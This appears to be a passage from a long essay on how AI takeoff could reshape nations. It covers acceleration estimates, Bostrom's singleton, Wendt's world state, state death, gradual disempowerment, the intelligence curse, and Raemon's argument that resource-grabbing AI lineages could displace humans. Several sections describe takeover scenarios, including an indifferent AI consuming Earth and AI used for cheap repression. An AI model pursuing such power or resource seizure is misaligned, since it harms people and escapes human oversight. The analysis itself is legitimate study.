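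If the product of the three quantities is greater than one, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is less than one, the effect fades. Estimates from past data are about 1 for the first quantity and about 6.5 for the third, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the Epoch index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point.

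These figures suggest that AI is not yet driving its own acceleration. The estimate is rough, as its authors say, and averages over a period when the effect was probably growing. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without human help, and that its doing so is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

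Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is most likely to begin in work computers can check. That would favour hacking over conquest, since a computer can test whether a break-in has worked, but a general cannot rehearse a whole war. A country might then be able to cripple its rivals' networks long before it could occupy their territory. Local opposition to data centres could also slow the acceleration. It stopped at least twenty American projects in the first three months of 2026.

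### Speed compared with lead and diffusion

Doubling time alone is a poor guide to who will hold power, which also depends on how far behind the others are and how quickly they can copy the leader. If rivals are one week behind and capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by less than 20%. If they are three years behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight, so in this example the slower takeoff is more dangerous for the rivals' independence.

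Diffusion limits how long a lead can last. If rivals can copy anything within six months, they will never be much more than six months behind, however large the leader's head start. Faster progress then increases the leader's advantage only if copying doesn't speed up as much. If AI cut the doubling time from twelve months to one and the copying time from six months to two weeks, the leader's advantage would remain a factor of 1.4. If copying still took six months, the advantage would be a factor of 64.

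The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by any standard used for AI, yet it still helped European states take control of much of Asia and Africa. Japan, which stayed independent, imported railways, factories, warships and foreign experts after 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905. It had almost four decades to do this, and a modern warship at that time stayed useful for years after it was built. A country that tried the same thing during a fast AI takeoff might have only months, and would probably need to buy or build AI nearly as good as the leader's before the takeoff began.

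## Nations under a single world authority

If one country, company or small group gained a decisive lead in AI and used it, others might be unable to refuse its orders. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls this kind of world a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and who holds which territory. Bostrom thinks conquest is only one of the ways a singleton could come about.

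A singleton need not use these abilities. Denmark might keep its present borders under one for a thousand years, but only with the singleton's permission, and it would have no ally to turn to if that permission ended.

### How a singleton differs from a world government or an empire

A world government is a singleton only if the great powers could not defy it. Bostrom also excludes a government of the whole Earth if there are independent space colonies within reach. But a singleton does not need ministers, a parliament or a capital. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people hardly notice from day to day.

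A hegemon is the strongest of several states and leads the others through threats, favours and shared rules. The United States was a hegemon after the Cold War, but it could not tax China or stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. An empire rules other peoples from a centre, usually with rivals beyond its frontier. Rome faced Parthia to the east and generals at home who kept taking the throne, so it was never secure enough to be a singleton, even within the world it knew.

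The most direct route to a singleton is for someone to get far ahead in AI or in building molecular-scale machines, and then stop everyone else from catching up. Countries could also create one by agreement, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations were each created after a world war. Bostrom describes two other routes in which nobody has to found the singleton. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, in which case he would count them as a single agency. Or a moral code might spread that tells its followers to favour one another. If followers traded only among themselves, an outsider would lose little when they made up a tenth of the world economy but nearly everything when they made up nine tenths, so the last holdouts would join out of self-interest.

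Nations could keep their own governments under such a code, but they would have no choice about anything it covered. A code that banned only certain weapons would hardly change national life, but one that dictated how to raise children would soon make nations much alike.

### Whether a singleton is more likely than not

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it is more likely true than not. One of his reasons is that people have organised themselves into increasingly large units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it ends with a single unit.

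In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. On average, the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, only one would remain in another 2,000 years.

Since 1945, however, the number of states has risen. The United Nations began with 51 members and has had 193 since 2011. A few of the new members, such as Switzerland, were old states that joined late, but most were former colonies or parts of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The largest states also hold a smaller share of the world's population than they once did. In 1800 about a third of all people lived in the Chinese empire, and after the First World War nearly a quarter lived in the British one. India, now the most populous state, has less than a fifth.

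Bostrom could reply that many of these new states soon joined larger unions. Slovenia, for example, left Yugoslavia in 1991 and entered the European Union in 2004. But members can leave the European Union, as Britain did in 2020, while a singleton can't let its members leave and arm against it. States have also often united against a common enemy, and a uniting world would have no enemy outside it, unless it feared a machine. The historical trend is therefore weak evidence for a singleton, because it shows that people can organise on a larger and larger scale, but not that the largest powers will give up final authority.

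Bostrom's second reason is that a singleton could solve problems that many independent powers perhaps cannot. In an arms race, every country might be better off if they all stopped, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, and a singleton could make them all stop. His other examples are a race to colonise space, in which competitors use up resources that everyone could have used, and evolutionary competition that leads to a terrible future. Support for a world authority may grow as such dangers become more obvious.

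Independent states have solved some global problems without a world authority. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to eradicate smallpox, and nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Countries had little to gain by cheating in those cases, but one that cheated on a treaty to limit AI might gain control of the world. That makes such a treaty much harder to keep and strengthens the case for an enforcer. Still, the need for a world authority doesn't guarantee that anyone will create it, and Bostrom accepts that people may resist if the drawbacks and risks look too great.

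Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control would make it easier to establish a singleton and to stop revolts against it, perhaps for ever. But strong encryption would make centralised control harder, because people could trade and organise in secret.

The hypothesis also has no deadline, which makes it more likely to come true. If a singleton has a 5% chance of forming in each century and lasts for ever once it forms, the chance that one exists after 2,000 years is 64%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. This reasoning fails if a world of several independent powers can also become permanently secure. If that has a 10% chance of happening in each century, a singleton is the final result only about a third of the time.

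### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt goes further than Bostrom and argues that a world state is inevitable. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that one will emerge in 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

He thinks two forces drive the process. One is military technology. States with no common protector arm themselves out of fear, and because the better-armed side tends to win, they keep developing more destructive weapons until war costs too much. The other is what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to accept that they have standing and rights, and those who are refused it resist when they can. Together these forces push the world through five stages:

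1. States recognise no rights in one another and conquer when they can.
2. They accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle their disputes without war.
4. They defend one another against any aggressor.
5. They hand the right to use force to a common authority.

Wendt considers only the last stage, a world state, stable. An earlier stage still allows limited wars, which kill people who gain little from them. States that merely keep the peace have no protection if one of them turns aggressive, and a member of a mutual-defence system can leave and rearm. The world may slip back a stage or two, but he expects the same pressures to move it forward again.

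Wendt argues that even an empire that conquered the world would break up in the long run unless it granted its subjects recognition, in which case it would become a proper world state. He explains the new states formed since 1945 in the same way, arguing that colonised peoples had to win recognition as nations before they could freely join anything larger. He therefore believes that a world state will be possible only if it embraces nationalism. This is a plausible account of decolonisation, but it makes his theory very hard to test, since mergers and break-ups both count in its favour.

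Wendt concedes that fear of war is not enough by itself. Nuclear states deter one another and may prefer an uneasy stand-off to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. The great powers also have the most to lose. He expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups like al-Qaeda.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable", arguing that very little except death is beyond human free will. *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, criticises every theory in which history moves towards a fixed end, including Wendt's. Path dependence means that early choices limit later ones, so a world that settled into a nuclear stand-off might stay in it.

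AI raises a further problem for Wendt's claim that empires are unstable. His reasons are that holding down unwilling people takes a lot of resources, and that a master gets no satisfaction from the respect of slaves he doesn't respect. But AI could let a ruler repress people with few resources, and an AI ruler might not want anyone's respect. The subjects would still want recognition but might have no way to fight for it. Wendt's argument is therefore much more convincing if advanced weapons spread widely than if one side gains a decisive advantage.

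### Kant's warning and later objections

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant concluded that a world republic was correct in theory but that states would refuse to join one, so he proposed a voluntary league of free states instead. He also warned against one power absorbing the others to form a "universal monarchy". He argued that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy. Kant believed that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart, and he preferred a peace based on balance and vigorous competition to the peace of despotism on "the graveyard of freedom".

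Scholars disagree about which kinds of world state Kant feared. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), thinks he opposed only one created by force. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, believes he feared any world state, however it began, and finds two reasons in his work. First, rulers allow their subjects some freedom because free people produce the wealth the state needs to compete with its rivals, and a world state would have no rivals. Second, citizens restrain rulers by following public affairs and objecting in large numbers, and few people would keep that up for decisions made far away about matters that hardly seem to affect them.

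AI would weaken one part of Kant's warning about a world state, that its laws would lose force over distance and it would fall into anarchy. Automated officials could apply the same law in every country. But they could do this equally well for a despot, and a lasting despotism would be worse for nations than one that collapsed.

Several later critics share Kant's worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), John Rawls expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by revolts in regions that wanted their freedom. Michael Walzer doubts that a global state could accommodate today's range of cultures, since some cultures and most orthodox religions survive only by staying partly separate. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that nobody could emigrate from a world government.

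The last two objections are especially strong for small groups. In the 1920s several thousand Mennonites left Canada for Mexico because Canadian provinces were forcing their children into English-language public schools. Under a singleton with the same policy, they would have had nowhere to go. Bostrom sees a similar danger for whole societies. A badly run state can lose people to its neighbours, copy their successes or fall to an invasion, but a singleton has no neighbours, so none of this can rescue people from a bad one.

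Mathias Koenig-Archibugi (2025) disagrees with the pessimists in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*. Wendt adds that the present system already has some despotism, because a sovereign state can kill foreigners without answering to them. Both sides could be right, since a democratic world state might treat nations better than today's great powers do and a despotic one might treat them far worse.

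### What would happen to nations inside a singleton

Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A good one might deliberately maintain different societies in case some of them failed. Whether today's nations would be among those societies depends on who or what is in charge. The table gives the likely results for nations under four types of world authority, assuming people survive.

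| World authority | Name and legal form | Effective power | Function | Membership | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic federation | Kept, without full sovereignty | Kept in local matters, lost over war | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept at first, may fade |
| One victorious nation | Kept by the victor, by others only with permission | Gained by the victor, mostly lost by others | Varies with the victor's policy | Usually kept | Often kept, sometimes stronger |
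| Personal dictatorship | Kept where useful to the dictator | Lost by every nation, including the dictator's | Passes to the dictator's officials or machines | At the dictator's mercy | May survive in private |
| AI indifferent to human groups | Kept only among humans | Lost wherever the AI wants something | Whatever people can still do for themselves | Kept while communities last | Open |

A democratic federation could leave a great deal to its members. In Wendt's version, culture, the economy and local politics need not become global, and countries might even keep their armies, as long as a common body could command a collective response to threats. France, for example, would keep its name, parliament, schools and citizens but lose the right to decide whether to go to war.

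The American states show what a single world authority might do to people's loyalties. Virginia has its own constitution, courts, taxes and criminal law, though it can't make treaties or secede. In 1861 Robert E. Lee, who disliked secession, gave up his career in the US Army because he would not fight against Virginia. Few Virginians would make that choice now. The state has kept its name, most of its functions and a good deal of power, but it has lost much of the attachment Lee felt. Most Americans share a language, and anyone from Ohio can become a Virginian by moving there.

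Quebec has had a very different history. Its French-speaking people came under British rule in 1763 and have lived in a Canadian federation since 1867. In 1995, 49.4% of Quebec's voters supported sovereignty. Language, schools and a separate legal tradition helped them remain a people, and their provincial government could protect all three. Whether nations survive in a world federation might therefore depend less on guaranteed borders than on who controls the schools and who may settle where.

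If one victorious nation ruled the world, the others would live more like minorities in an empire. The Ottoman sultans let Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews run their own schools and courts for marriage and inheritance, under religious leaders who answered to the sultan. These communities are known as millets, although the arrangements were less uniform in the early centuries than the name suggests. Their members paid an extra tax and had lower legal status than Muslims. The communities had no army or territory, but they kept their faith and their members for more than four hundred years.

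The millets are good evidence for Bostrom's remark, with two large qualifications. First, the empire preserved only the groups it recognised, which were religious. Bulgarians belonged to an Orthodox community led mostly by Greek speakers, and they campaigned for decades before the sultan allowed them their own church organisation in 1870. Second, the empire could turn against a group it had recognised. In 1915 the Ottoman government began to deport and kill the Armenians, and perhaps a million or more died. The Armenian nation survived partly because many Armenians lived in Russia and others escaped abroad, but a group persecuted by a singleton would have no such refuge.

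The victor's own nation would be safer, but it might not stay the same. In AD 212, when most Romans had never seen Rome, the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to almost all free people in the empire. If a victorious nation admitted the rest of the world, it would have to share its nationality with billions of strangers. If it refused, it would have to keep ruling them as inferiors, which Wendt thinks can't last.

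A personal dictator would have less reason than a victorious nation to favour any group. Stalin was Georgian, yet Georgia had no more say over him than Chechnya did. In February 1944 he deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia, and his government soon abolished their republic. A large share of them died. The survivors still thought of themselves as Chechens and Ingush, and in 1957, four years after Stalin's death, his successors restored the republic and let them return. A dictator with loyal machines could continue such a policy without relying on officials who might reverse it, and might also live much longer.

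An AI indifferent to human groups would neither hate nor protect any nation. LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a singleton may obliterate civilisation on coming to power, and an AI that used the whole Earth for its own purposes would leave no nations behind. An AI that needed less might stop people from building a rival and ignore everything else. Nations could then keep their laws, taxes and quarrels. The AI would be able to stop one nation from invading another but would have no interest in doing so. A small nation might have more freedom under this AI than under a dictator, but it might be no safer than it is now.

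### Conditions under which no singleton forms

The world would remain multipolar if nobody got far enough ahead to overpower the rest, or if even a large lead were not enough to do so. A large lead would not be enough under defence-dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. Nuclear weapons already provide something like this for the few countries that have them, as long as AI doesn't find a way to disable them. Small countries would benefit most if cheap defensive drones or secure software did the same for everyone, but a defence that only great powers could afford would leave their neighbours exposed.

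Countries could also agree to share power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Pogge to give a world body final authority over some matters and states final authority over others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney prefers a system in which states restrain one another through binding obligations, with no authority above them all.

Such agreements have to be strong enough to survive a sudden gain by one party, but a very strong one might itself be a singleton. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, describes a singleton as requiring only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. A treaty among the United States, China and others that machines enforced and nobody could ever leave might fit that description, even if no signatory had conquered the others. To avoid a singleton, the parties would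 have to keep some real ability to refuse or withdraw, and with it some risk of war.

Avoiding a single world authority would not by itself keep small nations independent. The three empires that divided Poland were rivals, and none of them could have ruled Europe alone. A democratic federation that could restrain all three would have been much safer for the Poles.

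## Whether states outlast their need for citizens

In a slow takeoff, rivals can keep pace with one another, and governments have time to pass laws and correct mistakes. If nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage and no singleton forms, existing states have a good chance of lasting. Their citizens may not do as well, because a government that gets its money, officials and soldiers from machines may have little reason to do what they want.

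### What governments can do to AI companies

For now, nearly all the computers that run AI models are in some country's territory. A large data centre needs land, building permits and a lot of electricity, and a government can tax it, inspect it or cut off its power. Even a company's ownership of the building depends on courts. A company that dislikes one government's rules can move, but it will then be subject to another government's rules.

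In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, looked for gaps in the rules but never openly defied them. It made slower versions that stayed just within the limits, and a year later the government restricted those as well.

Governments also want control over AI for their own defence. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, argues that the major democracies will no longer let private companies act independently where AI affects military power or national security. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, finds that commercial AI firms are increasingly embedded in national defence, a trend it calls "patriotic tech". This probably gives governments and AI firms more power over each other. For example, an intelligence agency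 that has rebuilt its work around one company's model can't easily do without that company.

Most countries have no leading AI company to control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), leaders at a summit in New Delhi in February asked whether the rest of the world would run on American or Chinese AI. They wanted reliable access to the technology without the risks of depending on foreigners. "Sovereign AI" programmes try to reduce that dependence by putting computers and models under a country's own law, but the operator of an Indian data centre with American chips would still need American permission to buy the next generation.

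Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whom Tom Reed quotes, expects most countries without their own frontier models to bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. If a dominant power wanted a military base or some of their land, these countries would have little to bargain with. Chatham House is more hopeful, because high defence spending and a boom in AI investment may help smaller and middle powers catch up.

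### How often states die

*The Return of Conquest?*, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, when there were about a third as many states as now. Each state therefore had roughly a one in 200 chance of disappearing each year. At that rate, the world would now lose about one state a year, and any given state would have a 77% chance of lasting fifty years.

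About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found that such deaths almost ceased after 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months. States can still end without conquest, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990.

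Powerful states were not reliably safer than weak ones. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. A country that falls far behind in AI might therefore be fairly safe if it is out of the way, but in great danger if two leading powers both want its chip factories.

In *State Death*, Fazal attributes much of the change since 1945 to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported. Her 2022 article also points to nuclear weapons and to trade, which lets countries buy what they might once have seized. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that Lemke also studied powers that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. But the norm seems to have lowered death rates more for them than for recognised states, which is odd if recognition is what protects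 a state.

The period since 1945 may be a poor guide to the coming decades. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, described the norm against conquest as crumbling. AI could also make conquest more profitable. Someone who conquered France today would need millions of French people to keep working, but would not need them if the factories were automated. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and nationalist resistance is an important predictor of which ones do. Automated surveillance would make that resistance harder to organise.

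Secure borders have not always been good for the people inside them. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend their territory. Zaire survived as a state, though its people got very little from it. Its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out, so he could concentrate on enriching himself.

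### Why rulers bargained with their subjects

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European rulers built states largely as a by-product of preparing for war. War required money and men, which rulers had to get from their subjects. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on income from royal property and to levy taxes only for war. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income. When ordinary people resisted such demands strongly enough, rulers made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal.

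Tilly uses an example from the historian Frederic Lane in which a prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on armed force and keeps the remaining 25. If his subjects threatened a revolt that would cost him another 20 to put down, he would do better to grant them any concession that cost him less than 20. If machines could put down the revolt for 1, he would have almost no reason to grant them anything.

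Many newer states missed this stage. Their armies got weapons and training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union, so their rulers had less need to bargain with the population, and the army often became much stronger than any other organisation in the country. A government that bought its security forces from an AI company would be in a similar position.

Tilly admitted that his essay offered few illustrations and no evidence "worthy of the name". A critic on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, argues that most early modern rulers raised money more by solving problems of cooperation than by threatening people. Cities, for example, formed leagues and pooled their resources for protection. In both accounts, rulers shared power because they needed something from other people.

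States may soon need fewer soldiers. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade used flying drones and ground vehicles carrying machine guns to capture Russian positions near Lyptsi, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) takes the assault as a sign that robotic warfare is moving the source of state power from citizens to firms. But soldiers piloted the machines remotely, and Ukraine still needed a very large army to hold the rest of the front.

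### How a government could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to AI. It describes how people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and consent. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because governments and companies can't run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this second kind of influence because we have never lived without it.

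The first thing citizens contribute is tax. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, so a government that wants more revenue has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. Dictatorships can have the same incentive. Kulveit and colleagues believe that investment in education contributed substantially to South Korea's and Taiwan's move to democracy about two generations later. If AI did most of the work, revenue would come mainly from AI profits, and a government could neglect its schools without losing much money.

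Citizens also staff the army, the police and the intelligence services. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats their families may lose their support. Automating these forces would weaken this check on the government. It would also make revolt harder, because AI could find the organisers of a protest before it began.

Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a law, and citizens can read the law and argue about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to draft more and more legislation, to interpret it and perhaps to decide cases. Laws might become so complicated that a person could not challenge a tax bill without asking an AI to explain them. Elections would continue, but politicians would depend on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

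Citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone planning it. A government that automates its tax office saves money and probably makes fewer mistakes. One that refuses to automate its army may lose a war to one that has. Rulers also like officials who don't take bribes or build up followings of their own. Each decision can be sensible by itself, even if it leaves citizens with a little less influence.

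Changes in the economy, culture and the state can speed one another up. Suppose a company replaces most of its workers and becomes very profitable. It spends some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules, while the unions that might have opposed it have lost members and money. Many voters get their news from AI assistants that the same company makes, and some confide in them more than in their friends. The government now depends on the company for taxes, which gives it its own reasons to loosen the rules. When it does, more workers lose their jobs.

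The obvious remedies can give the state more power over its citizens. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people depend on the state instead of on employers. The state can threaten to stop their payments, and they pay too little tax to have much leverage by withholding it. If the state regulates AI to protect people from manipulation, officials gain more say over what people read and hear. Giving voters more control over the state would help, unless AI had already shaped what voters want.

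Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy produces or what the government does. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The state could survive in either case, and might even be stronger.

Governments also look after people they don't need, such as pensioners, who do little paid work and no military service. Rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and among soldiers and officials who would probably refuse to cancel an election. Votes can protect people who contribute nothing else, as long as somebody will enforce the result. If machines enforced it, that protection would depend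 heavily on whether they obeyed the constitution or the people in office.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind, noting that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may conflict with the rest of the scenario, because if markets and governments failed people badly enough, riots, bankruptcies or a change of government could interrupt AI development while people still had some influence. Such an interruption would be much less likely if living standards rose throughout.

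### What oil-rich states suggest

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called a similar danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil wells needs engineers, guards and a port, and gains little revenue by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI revenue to need people even less, because oil eventually runs out and takes some workers to extract. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The intelligence curse would be setting in if rich democracies began to rely on AI companies for anything close to the Saudi share.

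Kuwait probably comes closest to a state that can do without its citizens' work. Its citizens pay no income tax, and oil provides most of the government's money. Foreigners are about two thirds of the population and do most of the work in private companies, while most employed citizens have government jobs. Kuwait's elected parliament could question ministers and block laws, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Kuwaitis are much better off than most people in the world, but they had no effective way to stop him.

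Norway has a lot of oil too, but its voters are firmly in charge. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and parliament decides how much of it to spend. But oil supplies only about 30% of the government's revenue. Norway still taxes wages and conscripts young men and women, so its government has never stopped needing its people. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage an enormous windfall, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a state with hardly any other income.

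A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove much. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a fairer comparison. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out that both were desperately poor in the 1970s, that each then had one ruler for decades, and that both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

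Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. Omanis had little economic power over their government, but the rebels could threaten it. Armed drones and constant surveillance might remove that kind of threat, so rulers with AI revenue might have less reason to be generous.

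Timing seems to matter as well. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it struck oil.

AI may also earn its owners less than oil does, because a rival company can train another model but nobody can make another North Sea. If ten companies sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it, and much of the gain would go to customers. Large profits might then go to the owners of land, chip factories and power stations, and a government could still fund itself by taxing those profits without needing many workers.

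The LessWrong reader also objects that the intelligence curse seems to assume AI will stop improving just when it can do every job but isn't yet dangerous, and that a few owners will then have stable control of it. If AI kept improving, the owners might be as powerless as everyone else.

### Whether a gentle takeoff could stay gentle

Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, believes that continued improvement in AI would eventually be disastrous even if the takeoff started well. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he supposes that superintelligent AI is somewhat kind and that people control it fairly well at first. Defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and an agreement sets Earth aside as a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what people want, and nobody is in overall charge. Raemon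 guesses that most biological humans would then die, die out or become uploads within 10 to 80 years, though he considers 80 very unrealistic.

His argument is about natural selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some will be more eager than others to grab resources, a trait their copies will tend to share. As long as the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter, no one loses much by leaving Earth alone. Once that matter runs out, the greediest lineages will own the most, and Earth will be one of the few things left to take.

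How long the greedy lineages take to catch up depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose they start with one millionth of what the others have. To catch up in 80 years, they would have to increase their relative size by about 19% a year, and to catch up in ten, they would have to quadruple it every year. At 2% a year, they would need about 700 years. Raemon expects rapid change because minds near the limits of intelligence would act hundreds or thousands of times faster than people do.

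Raemon doesn't think ordinary kindness would protect people. The United States repeatedly took land from Native Americans as it expanded, and gave a little of it back, mostly poor land, once its control was secure. He also describes trying hard not to harm the native creatures in the video game *Factorio*, but continually noticing how convenient it would be if they weren't living on the oil.

One person replied to him that if a region of space could be made impossible to conquer, humans would lose the rest of the universe but could keep their home. This is a version of defence-dominance, and Raemon doubts that any defence would hold for long against someone who owned whole galaxies. He gives more weight to the possibility that kinder AI systems would see the danger and agree to prevent it. That would solve the problem, but they would have to act while they were still strong enough to enforce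 the agreement, and waiting even a year might be too long.

Another commenter would rather deal with problems as they arise, arguing that someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, and that a detailed plan for a permanently good industrial future would have failed or done harm. A power strong enough to prevent Raemon's outcome might also be a tyranny that nobody could escape. Raemon agrees that people can't plan everything in advance, but thinks they can already see that permanent safeguards will be necessary.

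A third reply is that things could go badly without evolution. Humans carried out colonial conquests, so a few humans with obedient AI could treat the rest just as badly. Someone else points out that such rulers would be so rich that keeping everybody else alive would cost them almost nothing, if they wanted to.

Selection works as Raemon describes when nothing limits it. But his scenario already includes defences good enough to stop every AI that tries to take over. Whoever ran those defences might also be able to limit slower, legal growth, much as governments tax large companies and break up monopolies. Governments would have to act together, since a country that limited its own AI would fall behind one that did not.

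### Cheap weapons and small groups

Everything so far assumes that states can keep control of force. The political scientist Stephen Sims argues in The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* that AI and drones may make power depend less on who holds territory. On 13 June 2025, Israel launched explosive drones from inside Iran and destroyed radars and missile sites just before its bombers arrived. AI had helped select the targets. On 1 June, Ukraine had used cargo trucks to launch a similar attack deep inside Russia.

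These attacks show that a border protects a country less than it used to, but states planned and carried out both. They are weaker evidence that small groups will be able to do the same, since Israel's success depended on a large intelligence service as well as cheap drones. Sims does not expect the nation state to end. According to New Books Network, he thinks states will become more powerful at home and more vulnerable to attack from outside, while other groups and international technological systems take over some of their authority.

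In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which led to civil wars and uprisings and then helped to strengthen the modern nation state. Nearly two hundred years passed between Gutenberg's Bible and the Peace of Westphalia, but a slow AI takeoff might give governments only ten or twenty years to adapt.

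Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025) goes further and predicts that an intelligence explosion would probably cause state collapse or regime change even in the best case. He thinks Congress would have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. But regime change and state collapse are very different. France has replaced its constitution many times since 1789 and is still the same country. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and for years nobody could enforce laws across the country, yet it stayed on the map and remained a member of the United Nations.

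*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) covers both dangers in this section, a state too strong for its citizens and one too weak to protect them. It builds on the argument of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and an absent one. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, or on one side and then the other. For example, after a few drone attacks on power stations or parliaments, many voters would accept surveillance that they would reject today, and the government might keep it long after the attacks stopped.

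### What a slow takeoff would protect

A state's name and legal form are most likely to survive if the takeoff is slow. Other governments have reasons to keep recognising a state even when it can't govern, as they did with Somalia, and they will sometimes restore one that has been conquered, as they did with Kuwait. If the norm against conquest collapses, small states that lie between AI powers will lose much of this protection.

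A state's power over its territory could well increase, but its citizens might have a smaller share of that power. Public services could still improve. An automated health service would be cheap to run, and a rich ruler might provide a good one out of kindness or caution, as in Oman. The citizens would have no sure way to keep it if a later ruler decided to withdraw it.

Citizenship is less secure than it looks. A government that needs workers and soldiers usually gains from having more citizens, but one that shares out AI profits has to pay for each of them. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. The government says it is correcting fraud and mistakes in the records, but it also now has fewer people to support. A rich state with no use for labour might do the same, or stop admitting newcomers.

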